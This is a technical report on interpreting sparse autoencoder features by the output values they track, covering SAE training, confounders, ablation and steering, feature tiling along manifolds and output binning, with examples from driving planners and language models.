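# Interpreting sparse autoencoder features by the output values they track

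## Sparse autoencoder features and numerical outputs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activity of another network from a few elements of a large dictionary. These elements are called features, and each has an activation on every input, usually zero. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, turned to SAEs because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Most SAE research concerns language models, where researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it. When a network outputs a number, such as a steering command, a forecast or a quality score, an analyst can also check at which output values a feature is active. This analysis has no single named standard procedure, and its methods come from SAE research, general statistics and experiments on network internals.

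A feature that is active mostly when a car brakes hard may represent something else that happens at the same time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) contains an example. The paper's planner takes a front-camera image, four seconds of past motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right), and plans the next five seconds of driving. One group of 36 features tended to fire on the same scenes. In the 50 scenes that activated the group most strongly, braking averaged two standard deviations above the norm. All 50 were also left turns, and the car was moving slowly. These scenes alone don't show whether the group represents braking, turning left, low speed or something in the image that accompanies all of these.

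### Hidden activations and the sparse code

A network computes its output in layers. At any chosen layer an input produces a list of numbers, the hidden activation vector $x$, from which the later layers compute the output. In the driving planner this vector has 384 entries. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, approximate such a vector as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of feature directions:

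$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ on this input, and $d_j$ is the feature's direction, which is the same for all inputs. Networks seem to store more of these directions than they have neurons, which is called superposition. This is why an SAE's dictionary usually has more features than the vector it reconstructs has dimensions.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns $x$ into the code $z$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give as the baseline:

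$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions $d_j$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. Nothing in that loss keeps the code sparse, so designers add a constraint. The older method adds an L1 penalty, the sum of all activations times a chosen constant $\lambda$:

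$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ silences more features. It also shrinks the activations that survive, so a feature's mean activation comes out too low.

The other common method, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest encoder scores on each input:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}))$$

Gagvani and colleagues used this form with $k = 24$ and 384 features, and set any negative survivors to zero.

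Under TopK, whether a feature is active depends on the other features' scores as well as its own. A feature with a score of 0.8 is active if the 24th-largest score is 0.7, but inactive if 24 other features score above 0.9. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this matters in language models by rephrasing texts without changing their meaning and checking whether active features stayed active. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive after rephrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. So a feature may be inactive at high output values merely because those inputs activate many other features more strongly.

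Weak activations also need careful interpretation because they can be less specific than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script in a small language model. Arabic made up 98% of the text fragments on which the feature was strongly active, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. A firing rate doesn't capture this difference because it counts every activation above zero equally.

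A good reconstruction does not prove that the SAE has found the directions the network uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two underlying features always occur together in the data, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

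### Kinds of numerical output

The simplest case is a network that regresses a single number, such as one that maps a camera image to a steering command. The output range is continuous and the analyst must choose how to cut it into bins. Sometimes the analyst must also construct the number. The driving planner produces a whole path, and Gagvani and colleagues reduce it to a brake magnitude,

$$\beta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\max(0, -a_\tau)$$

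where $a_\tau$ is the planned acceleration at step $\tau$ and $T$ is 20 quarter-second steps. The formula averages the decelerations and counts every moment of speeding up as zero. A brief emergency stop and a long gentle slowdown can therefore have the same $\beta$, and a feature specific to emergency stops would look less specific than it is.

Other networks produce a probability for each of many bins. Some robot models treat a movement as a choice among action tokens, each standing for one small interval of motion, and some forecasting models quantise future values in the same way. TabPFN, a network that makes predictions for tables of data, has a version of this that its developers call a bar distribution. As Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, the network divides the target range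 into $K$ bins and assigns probability $p_k$ to bin $k$. The point prediction is the weighted average

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\mu_k$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean value within bin $k$. The variance adds the spread inside each bin to the spread between bins:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\sum_k p_k v_k}_{\text{inside bins}} + \underbrace{\sum_k p_k(\hat{y}-\mu_k)^2}_{\text{between bins}}$$

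with $v_k$ the variance within bin $k$. The average can mislead. A network that puts half its probability near 10 and half near 50 has a point prediction of 30, a value it treats as almost impossible. A feature active on such inputs would seem to track outputs around 30 if the analyst used only the average, so it is worth checking the bin probabilities as well.

A score is also a single number, but it rates something, such as a candidate answer or path. The planner of Gagvani and colleagues generates 50 candidate paths, predicts the error of each and selects the one with the lowest predicted error. Their SAE reads a vector that all 50 candidates share, so each scene has one code and 50 scores. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studies driving models in which each candidate path has its own hidden vector, so features can differ between candidates in the same scene. An analyst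 has to know whether the candidates share a vector before deciding what counts as one example.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Asking whether a feature "goes with braking" can mean at least four things, because braking appears at several points in the data.

| Quantity | Driving planner | Network that scores answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input value | The car's speed and acceleration over the past four seconds | A measurable property of the answer, such as its length |
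| True value | The path the car went on to drive | The answer's correctness, where a fact settles it |
| Human or reward label | Raters' score for a path | A person's rating of the answer |
| Network's own output | The path the planner selects, and its brake magnitude | The score the network computes |

These quantities tend to move together. A car that is already slowing down will usually slow down further, and a competent planner will plan for that, so a feature that only copies recent deceleration will also correlate with planned braking. Mistaking a copied input for a planned output is a real risk in this planner. Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through it, pairing each with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories. The instruction alone accounted for 26.1% of the variation in feature activations, the motion history alone for 24.0%, and the image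 alone for 14.3%. Interactions between the image and the other two inputs accounted for a further 18.5%.

The more accurate a network is, the harder it is to tell whether a feature tracks the network's output or the true value. If a forecaster is nearly always right, a feature that tracks its forecasts also tracks the facts, and only the inputs where the forecaster is wrong can distinguish the two. Replacing the output with the true value or a human rating changes the question to whether the network holds information about the world or about people's judgements. The network may hold that information without using it in its answer.

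### Top-activating inputs and output values

The usual way to interpret a feature is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. This shows what activates the feature, but less about how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a language-model feature that is active on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". They compared descriptions written from top-activating inputs with descriptions written from a feature's effect on the output. The input-based descriptions were generally better at predicting what activates the feature, and the output-based ones at predicting what happens when the feature is amplified. Combinations of the two did best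 overall.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that a single feature rarely both reflects the input and has a clear effect on the output. In the language models they examined, features in early layers mostly reflected the input, and features with clear effects on the output appeared mainly in later layers. The same gap appears in driving models. In one scene that Motzkus and Bernhard examined, the most active features were not the ones that contributed most to the selected path's score. A feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but contributed negatively to the score of the straight path.

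To interpret a feature by output values, the analyst sorts all examples by the number the network produced and records how often, or how strongly, the feature is active at each level. This includes examples where the feature is inactive, which an analyst looking only at top-activating inputs would miss. The 50 scenes that activate a feature most strongly may all show hard braking, even though the feature is zero in thousands of other hard-braking scenes. Output values alone do not reveal what in the input activates the feature, so the two methods complement each other. An activation profile of this kind records only which outputs the feature accompanies, whereas the output-centric descriptions of Gur-Arieh and colleagues state what the feature's direction promotes, which they determine by amplifying the feature or reading the network's weights.

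### Ablation and steering

To learn whether a feature changes the output, a researcher has to change the feature. Ablation removes its contribution while the network runs. If $f(x)$ is the output that the later layers compute from the hidden vector $x$, the effect of feature $j$ on that input is

$$\Delta_j(x) = f(x) - f(x - z_j d_j)$$

A positive $\Delta_j$ means the feature was increasing the number. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) applies this calculation to networks that store images as functions from coordinates to pixel values, and records the change at every pixel. Motzkus and Bernhard set the feature to its average over the dataset instead of zero. This measures the effect of the feature's deviation from that average, which can be much smaller than the effect of removing the feature if it is nearly always on.

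Steering raises or lowers a feature's activation. Gagvani and colleagues replace $z_j$ with $\max(0, z_j + \alpha s_j)$, where $s_j$ is a typical size of variation for that feature and $\alpha$ takes the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Testing several values of $\alpha$ shows whether the output moves steadily in one direction. Steering can reach activations that never occur naturally. In a language model, the resulting damage is easy to see. When Arad and colleagues pushed one feature too far, the model repeated the word "school" over and over. A network that outputs a number gives no such visible sign, because a badly distorted hidden vector still yields a number that may look reasonable.

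### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is co-occurrence, meaning that the feature fires more often when the output lies in a certain range. A confounder, a property of the scenes that is related to both the feature and the output, can produce this by itself. For example, suppose a feature fires on 70% of scenes with a red light and 5% of scenes without one, whatever the planner does. If 80% of hard-braking scenes contain a red light and 10% of the others do, the feature will fire on 57% of the hard-braking scenes and 11.5% of the rest.

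A stronger claim is that the association remains after controlling for base rates and known input factors. In the example it does not, because among red-light scenes the feature fires equally often with and without hard braking. From here on, "output tracking" means an association that remains after these controls. Whether a feature meets this definition still depends on which factors the analyst included. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places all observational evidence on the lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, where evidence of association is not enough to support claims about the effects of an intervention. This includes associations that remain after controls, although the controls make them more informative.

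The strongest of the three claims is causal contribution, meaning that changing the feature changes the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden activations) relies on with the features that a language model's true-or-false answer is sensitive to. Ablating features in both groups flipped the answer much more often than ablating the same number that only the probe used. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that picking the features with the strongest statistical association is not the best way to find ones that steer well.

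A feature can also contribute causally and still fail the test with controls. If a feature fired on every red light and at no other time, comparing red-light scenes could not reveal its effect because the feature would not vary among them, even if the planner braked for red lights only through that feature. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a related case in a network that counts objects in images. In its middle layers, altering the activations at the objects' positions could change the predicted count, though a probe could not read the precise total there. Finding no association in observational data is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no effect.

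Interventions also have limits. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had partly fixed at random, and the random versions did as well on a test of causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). An effect on the output is therefore more convincing when random directions of similar size don't produce it. A feature's causal effect may also reflect a correlation in the training data. Motzkus and Bernhard found that a feature for a car close ahead influenced a model's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars ahead and traffic lights often appear together.

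Gagvani and colleagues ranked feature 137 highest for braking. They steered it in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active, and at the highest setting brake magnitude rose in every scene, by an average of 0.715 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the feature contributes causally to braking in those scenes. It does not show at which levels of braking the feature is active without steering. A feature that adds a little braking everywhere would pass the same test as one active only during emergency stops.

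## Why a feature may respond to only part of a range

A plot of a feature's activation against planned braking may show strong activation in the middle of the range and none during gentle braking or emergency stops. An SAE can produce this pattern even when the planner stores braking as one smooth quantity, because the SAE may divide that quantity among several features. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that the planner treats medium braking as a separate category.

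### Rising and peaked profiles

A network can store a quantity $s$ most simply along a single direction $d$, so that the hidden vector contains $s\,d$. One SAE feature is then enough to track the quantity, and its activation rises steadily with $s$. The alternative is tiling, in which several features share the quantity and each is active over a limited interval that overlaps with its neighbours' intervals. Place cells in the hippocampus are a biological example. Each cell fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, and the combination of active cells indicates where the animal is. A cell's tuning curve plots its response against the quantity, and a feature's activation profile is the same kind of plot with the network's output on the horizontal axis.

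Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a clear case of tiling in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in text of fixed width, the model must track the number of characters in the current line. The researchers used a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE, and averaged each feature's activation at every character count. For ten features, this average varied smoothly and strongly with the count. One feature was active at roughly 35–55 characters and another at 45–65, so if both are active, the count is probably between 45 and 55. For most counts, two features were active, and features that responded to higher counts covered wider intervals.

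The vectors for the count lie on a curve that twists through about six dimensions, even though a linear probe on the same model predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a straight line would work badly because neighbouring counts must be some minimum distance apart to be distinguishable. With 150 counts on a line, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. A curve separates neighbours while keeping all the vectors at similar lengths. An accurate linear probe therefore does not guarantee that any single feature rises with the quantity.

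Both shapes can occur together. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined how features in two Gemma models respond to ordered quantities. For the nesting depth of brackets, the smaller model had a feature for depth zero, a feature that rose with depth and a feature that peaked at the greatest depth. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean. In the layer with the most selective features, 15 of the top 20 features for bracket depth were selective and four rose or fell steadily. For the order of magnitude of numbers in text, 12 of 20 were selective, none rose or fell steadily, and the curves were erratic. A probe could still predict the magnitude from that model's activations, with an $R^2$ of 0.54 on new examples, so a network can represent a quantity even when no feature tracks it in an orderly way.

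### How a cutoff turns a curve into intervals

The intervals follow from the encoder formula. Before ReLU, a feature's score is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, so if $x$ moves along a straight line as the quantity grows, the score can only rise, fall or stay constant. After ReLU, the feature may be zero up to some point and rise from there, but it cannot peak in the middle of the range.

On a curve it can. Suppose the hidden vector moves around a circle of radius 1 as an angle $\theta$ changes, and the encoder weights of feature $j$ point towards the angle $\theta_j$. With a threshold $c$, its activation is

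$$z_j = \max(0,\ \cos(\theta-\theta_j) - c)$$

This is a cosine with its lower part cut off. With $c = 0$ the feature is active on half the circle, with $c = 0.5$ on a third, and with $c = 0.9$ on about a seventh. In *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019), the same shape is the optimal response for a different kind of network, trained so that similar inputs produce similar activity.

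TopK can also produce a peak, because it keeps a feature active only if its score is among the $k$ highest. For example, suppose $k = 1$ and three features have scores $1-s$, $s$ and a constant 0.6, where $s$ is a quantity between 0 and 1. The feature with the constant score is active only when $s$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Its profile shows a sharp band in the middle of the range, even though its score does not depend on $s$.

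### Why tiling can lower the loss

An SAE could represent a circle with four features, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 or 24 features on points from a circle, using an L1 penalty. The larger SAEs divided the circle into smaller arcs, which slightly lowered the total loss.

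A little geometry shows where the gain comes from. With four directions, a point halfway between two of them needs an activation of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total. A feature pointing straight at the point would need an activation of only 1. The L1 penalty charges for the total, so directions closer to the data are cheaper. If $n$ evenly spaced directions reconstruct every point exactly from its two nearest directions, the average total activation is

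$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

| Features on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Share of the circle on which each is active | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 50% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 25% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 8% | 1.01 |

These figures are idealised, since a trained encoder only approximates the exact activations, but they fit the small improvement that Michaud and colleagues saw. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, which they used for a related set of experiments, going from 4 to 24 features would lower the loss by about 0.027 per point for points of squared length 1. The circle is the same in every row of the table, so a feature's interval is narrower in the last row only because the SAE had more features.

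In a real network, features spent on one curve are unavailable for anything else. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of allocation. If concept $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, and the loss on it falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ when it receives $n_i$ features, the best allocation is

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

so common concepts receive more features. In the worst case, tiling a common curve leaves few features for rarer concepts. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct concepts, because a single common curve absorbed most of the rest.

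The same study also gives the best reason to think that tiling may be less widespread than this suggests. Every point on the circle had the same length. When the researchers let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a concept could be present faintly or strongly, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, probably one for each sign. The tiling probably stopped because a feature with a fixed threshold no longer responds to a fixed arc. With a threshold of 0.45, a feature would be active within 26° of its direction for points of length 0.5, but within 77° for points of length 2. With a threshold of zero, the arc is the same for every length. Michaud and colleagues could not establish which case describes real networks.

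### Capture, tiling and dilution

The circle experiments involve one quantity at a time, whereas a driving scene has a speed, a turn, a distance to the next car and much else. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model a hidden vector as a sum of points on several manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

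Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in this input, $m_i$ is the current value of concept $i$, and $f_i$ places that value in the hidden space. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the sum of feature directions assumed in SAEs. The number of coordinates needed to describe a position on a manifold can be smaller than $q$, the dimension of the flat space that contains it. For example, a position on a circle or a helix takes one number to describe, but the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane and the helix spans three dimensions.

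An SAE captures a manifold, in this framework, if one small fixed group of features reconstructs every point on it. All the features in the group take part along the whole manifold, and their activations serve as coordinates. An analyst would see broad profiles with no narrow peaks. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible when four conditions hold:

- The manifold lies in a flat space of $q$ dimensions.
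- The dictionary contains $q$ features whose directions span exactly that space.
- No two directions in the dictionary are too similar. Their largest cosine similarity must be below $1/(2q-1)$.
- The SAE reconstructs points on the manifold with an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

An idealised decoder then reconstructs the manifold from those $q$ features with an error proportional to $\varepsilon$.

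The third condition is strict. For a circle the limit is $1/3$, so directions must be at least 71° apart, but neighbours in the table's eight-feature dictionary are only 45° apart. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a dictionary that already tiles. The idealised decoder is also more capable than a trained encoder, because it chooses features one by one and recalculates what remains to be explained after each choice, while an SAE computes all its scores in a single pass. The proof also allows negative coefficients, but SAE activations can't be negative. The theorem identifies dictionaries that make capture possible, but it doesn't show that training will find them or that the encoder will use them.

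When more than $q$ features are available for a manifold, the SAE can assign different features to different regions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of this. In shattering, each region has its own feature and the features rarely fire together. In dilution, several redundant features fire in each region, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold.

| | Features used for the manifold | Features active at one point | Expected profiles |
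|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About $q$ | The whole group | Broad, covering most of the range |
| Shattering | Many more than $q$ | One or very few | Narrow, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many more than $q$ | Several redundant ones | Overlapping, of mixed width and shape |

To see when each occurs, the researchers generated data from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight types such as circles, helices, spheres and line segments, in a 128-dimensional space. Each example was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million examples, using nine values of $k$ from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they kept only about as many features as its space has dimensions and measured how much of the manifold's contribution those features could reconstruct.

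Capture was best near $k = 4$ and got worse at lower and higher values. With fewer active features, unrelated manifolds shared features. With many more, redundant features fired at every point (dilution). Even $k = 4$ is a compromise, because four active features for four manifolds leaves one per manifold on average, and a single feature can't supply both coordinates of a circle. The best $k$ also depends on the criterion, since the patterns of which features fire together separated the manifolds most cleanly when $k$ was about 8 to 16. The driving planner's SAE has 24 active features, but nobody knows how many quantities a driving scene involves, so we can't tell from that number alone which regime the SAE is in.

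### Years and days in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on the language model Llama-3.1-8B and tested them with short prompts that varied in one thing, such as the year in a sentence about the date. The SAEs did not achieve capture. Reconstruction of each manifold kept improving as the researchers added features well past the dimension of its space, which suggests dilution.

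When the values were years, the most active features had smooth, localised, overlapping profiles. Most of the SAEs had some features that carried information about the decade and others that followed the last digit, becoming active once every ten years. Grouping the years into decades would hide the last-digit features, because each bin would average over a full cycle and the profile would look flat.

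For days of the week, the researchers sampled points in the space around the manifold and marked which feature was most active at each. The features divided the space into regions for individual days, but the shape of the regions depended on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs separated the days by angle, and SAEs with an L1 penalty separated them with straight cuts. The edge of a feature's interval can therefore come from the SAE's design rather than from a boundary in the language model.

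The model seems to treat these quantities as continuous. When the researchers moved the hidden vector gradually from one value to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the possible answers changed smoothly. Raising a single feature instead pushes the vector in a straight line, away from the curve. A feature can therefore give weak or strange steering results even if it belongs to a quantity the model uses.

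### How data density shapes the tiles

If features share out a range, something has to determine where each one sits and how wide it is. Neuroscience offers a precise theory. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, asked how $N$ noisy cells with a limited total firing rate should divide a quantity $s$ to transmit the most information about it. If $p(s)$ is how often each value occurs in the environment, the optimal density of cells $d(s)$ and the width of their tuning curves $w(s)$ are

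$$d(s) = N\,p(s), \qquad w(s) \propto \frac{1}{N\,p(s)}$$

Under the theory, a value ten times as common should have ten times as many cells nearby, each with a tenth of the tuning width. In recordings from cats and monkeys, it explained between 40% and 69% of the variation in tuning widths for the four sensory properties with suitable data, including sound frequency and the speed of moving images.

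This principle applies to SAEs only by analogy, because an SAE has no noisy cells and minimises a different loss. Ganguli and Simoncelli also doubt that the principle extends to the later brain areas that produce actions, which would be the closest counterpart to the layers near a network's output.

In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 100 hidden units on one-second sound waves between 10 and 80 Hz. When all frequencies were equally common, the units' receptive fields (the frequencies to which each unit responded) covered the range evenly. When they made frequencies near 45 Hz much more common, the receptive fields clustered more densely around 45 Hz. They suggest that place cells crowd near rewards for the same reason, since an animal that spends more time near food also gets more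 experience there.

This autoencoder was trained on the sounds themselves, not on another network's activations, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the SAEs in this report. Its sparsity penalty also pushes every unit towards the same total squared activity and discourages units from firing together, unlike an L1 penalty or a fixed $k$. Where data are common, a unit reaches that total over a narrower interval, so the penalty itself favours narrow, closely packed units there.

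Ordinary SAEs should respond to density in the same direction, though perhaps less strongly. In the idealised circle, the surplus activation that tiling can remove shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$. Applying the allocation rule of Michaud and colleagues to stretches of one curve, with $\beta = 2$, gives a feature density proportional to the cube root of the data density. A stretch with eight times as many examples would then have features packed twice as closely. This estimate is rough, and the exact power would depend on the loss. Tiling can still occur when the data is uneven. In *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026), a different type of network covered a ring with localised receptive fields even when some parts of the ring had more data than others.

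The intervals in Claude 3.5 Haiku may also widen partly because high character counts are rarer. Nearly every line of text reaches 10 characters, but only long lines reach 140. Gurnee and colleagues compare the widening to how animals perceive numbers, since animals also find larger numbers harder to tell apart.

### On/off regions in a 3D model

*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the quantity is a position in space. Dora-VAE, a network that compresses and rebuilds 3D objects, represents each object by 4,096 hidden vectors, each tied to a point sampled from the object. The researchers trained an SAE on vectors from 53,000 objects. It had 512 features, with an average of eight active per vector. Most features marked regions, which appeared as stripes across an axis, and some marked several separate stripes, although three features that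 each rose along one axis could in principle represent a position. A feature's activation mainly indicated whether a point was in its region and gave little information about how far along the axis the point was.

Interventions showed that these features affect the output. One feature was active mainly at the positive end of the vertical axis. When the researchers gradually removed it, parts of the object vanished and reappeared elsewhere without moving through the space in between. When they replaced one feature with another that marked a different region along the same axis, the affected parts moved to that region with their local shape intact.

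Miao and colleagues also ran 848,000 ablations, each in small steps from no removal to complete removal. The reconstruction error typically changed little at first, rose quickly around a transition point and then levelled off. The features with the largest effects had the sharpest transitions. The researchers conclude that the network itself encodes position in discrete states.

The tiling results suggest that position could instead be continuous inside Dora-VAE, with the SAE dividing it into stripes. Removing one stripe's feature would then take the hidden vector off the curve, and we shouldn't expect the decoder to move the shape smoothly to a neighbouring position. The decoder may also be partly responsible for the sharp transitions, because it predicts whether each point in space is occupied, which is nearly a yes-or-no answer. A better test would move the vector along the curve from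 one position to the next, as Bhalla and colleagues did with days, and check whether the shape jumps or moves smoothly.

### Reading a peaked profile

These studies all concern quantities in the input or inside the network, such as counts, dates and positions. The same reasoning applies to an output value if the network stores it along a curve, but direct evidence requires experiments on networks that output numbers.

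Suppose a planner is trained mostly on ordinary traffic, with many gentle slowdowns and few emergency stops. If its SAE divides the braking range among features, gentle braking may have several narrow features and hard braking a single wide one. The hard-braking feature can be real, in that it fires reliably in that range and ablating it changes the plan, but its width would still reflect how few emergency stops the data contained. It would be a mistake to conclude from the narrower gentle-braking features that the planner distinguishes gentle levels more finely, unless its own behaviour shows the same difference. The rarest levels might have no feature of their own.

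A single peaked feature also reveals little about the whole quantity. Its label may describe one interval, or whatever else the examples in that interval have in common. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up to the line-break study, found hill-shaped profiles for position in openly available models, and also found that automatically generated labels often missed what the features did in counting. Ablating one such feature can make an important quantity look minor when the effect is averaged over all examples, because the ablation affects only the examples in the feature's interval, and active neighbours may preserve part of the information.

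An analyst can test how much the data determines a feature's position and width by training a second SAE on equal numbers of examples at each output level, much as Amil and colleagues compared even and uneven sampling. If the peaks' positions or widths change more than they do between SAEs trained from different random seeds, the original intervals depended on how common each output was.

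## Measuring activation across output bins and grouping features

An analyst builds activation profiles from a table in which each row records the network's numerical output and every feature's activation for one example. Binning the outputs, estimating the sampling error and comparing the profiles are mostly ordinary statistics. SAE studies rarely apply all of these steps to a network's own numerical output, and the closest example involves a network that interprets recordings from mouse brains.

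### Recording outputs and activations

The outputs should come from the original network, with the SAE reading the hidden vectors but not replacing them. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA, a network that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements, each coded as seven tokens with 256 possible values. When they replaced the hidden vectors at layer 16 with the SAE's reconstructions, the success rate on simulated tasks fell from 68% to zero, although the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance. They think small errors change which token the network selects, and the wrong movements then compound. A second robot model with continuous outputs kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer they tried. Outputs recorded from OpenVLA with the SAE inserted would often differ from those of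 the original network.

Each row should also record which episode the example came from (a drive, a robot's attempt at a task or a recording session), because examples from one episode are not independent. The SAE should not have been trained on any of these examples. For instance, Gagvani and colleagues trained their SAEs on 415,663 driving scenes and analysed 106,360 others.

The SAEs of Jin and colleagues use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of examples. A feature's activation on one example can therefore depend on the other examples in the batch. If the analyst sorted the examples by output before encoding them, each batch would cover a narrow range of outputs, and the cutoff for keeping an activation would differ from bin to bin. The analyst can avoid this by shuffling the examples first or by using one fixed activation threshold for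 all of them.

Features that almost never fire must be excluded. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) requires at least 100 firings before using statistics such as a feature's mean activation when active. Gagvani and colleagues kept features that fired on 0.5–50% of scenes, which left 258 of 384. The lower limit corresponds to about 530 firings, or 53 per bin if the feature is unrelated to the output and there are ten bins of equal size. The upper limit suited their search for features that fire on the same scenes, but it is less useful for profiles because a feature that fires on 60% of scenes may still fire much more strongly as the output rises.

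### Choosing the bins

Some networks have bins built into their output vocabulary. The robot model in *MolmoAct* (2025) divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins of equal width between the 1st and 99th percentiles of its data. These limits keep a few extreme movements from widening the bins, but leave the most extreme 2% of movements without bins of their own.

Splitting 10,000 examples across 256 bins, one per token, would leave an average of 39 in each, too few for a stable profile. Merging neighbouring tokens into 16 groups of 16 would raise the average to 625. This loses little, because neighbouring tokens stand for nearly the same movement. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) scored a retrained version of OpenVLA both on exact tokens and on whether its tokens fell within five bins of the correct one. Retraining slightly lowered exact accuracy but clearly raised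 accuracy within five bins, so the exact token is partly noise.

When the output is continuous, the analyst can make the bins equally wide or give them equal numbers of examples. Suppose a planner produces brake magnitudes between 0 and 4 m/s² on 10,000 scenes, and one feature fires on 45 of the 50 scenes above 3 m/s² and on no others.

| | Four equal-width bins | Four equal-frequency bins |
|---|---|---|
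| Scenes per bin | 8,600, 1,100, 250 and 50 | 2,500 each |
| Contents of the top bin | Only braking above 3 m/s² | The 50 hardest stops and 2,450 milder ones |
| Feature's firing rate in the top bin | 90% | 1.8% |

Equal-width bins keep the rare extremes separate but leave few examples for measuring them. Equal-frequency bins, which some astronomy models use in their vocabulary, give the activation rate in each bin similar precision but mix the extremes with much more ordinary cases. They also divide the crowded part of the range very finely, so the difference in braking between neighbouring bins may be too small for a passenger to notice.

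A practical compromise is to place bin edges at percentiles that get closer together towards the extreme, such as the 50th, 75th, 90th, 97th and 99.5th. If there are many exact zeros, they should have their own bin, since percentiles cannot separate identical values. It is best to fix the edges before looking at any feature and then repeat the analysis with different edges, because a peak that disappears when the edges move slightly is not worth interpreting.

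Another way to deal with having too many examples in the middle bins is to discard data. *Arguing Machines* (2017) describes a network trained to predict steering angles, mostly from recordings of straight driving. The researchers divided the angles between −10° and 10° into one-degree ranges and capped the number of frames from each, basing the cap on the range with the fewest frames. They did this to stop the network from favouring small angles, not to interpret features. For a feature's profile, discarding frames makes the estimates for common bins less precise without improving those for rare bins, so it is usually better to keep all the data and calculate a separate rate for each bin.

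### Firing rate and mean activation

Let bin $b$ contain $n_b$ examples, and let $z_i$ be a feature's activation on example $i$. The firing rate in the bin is

$$r_b = \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b} \mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z_i>0]$ is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. If $m_b$ is the average activation on just the examples where the feature fires, the average over all examples in the bin is

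$$a_b = r_b\,m_b$$

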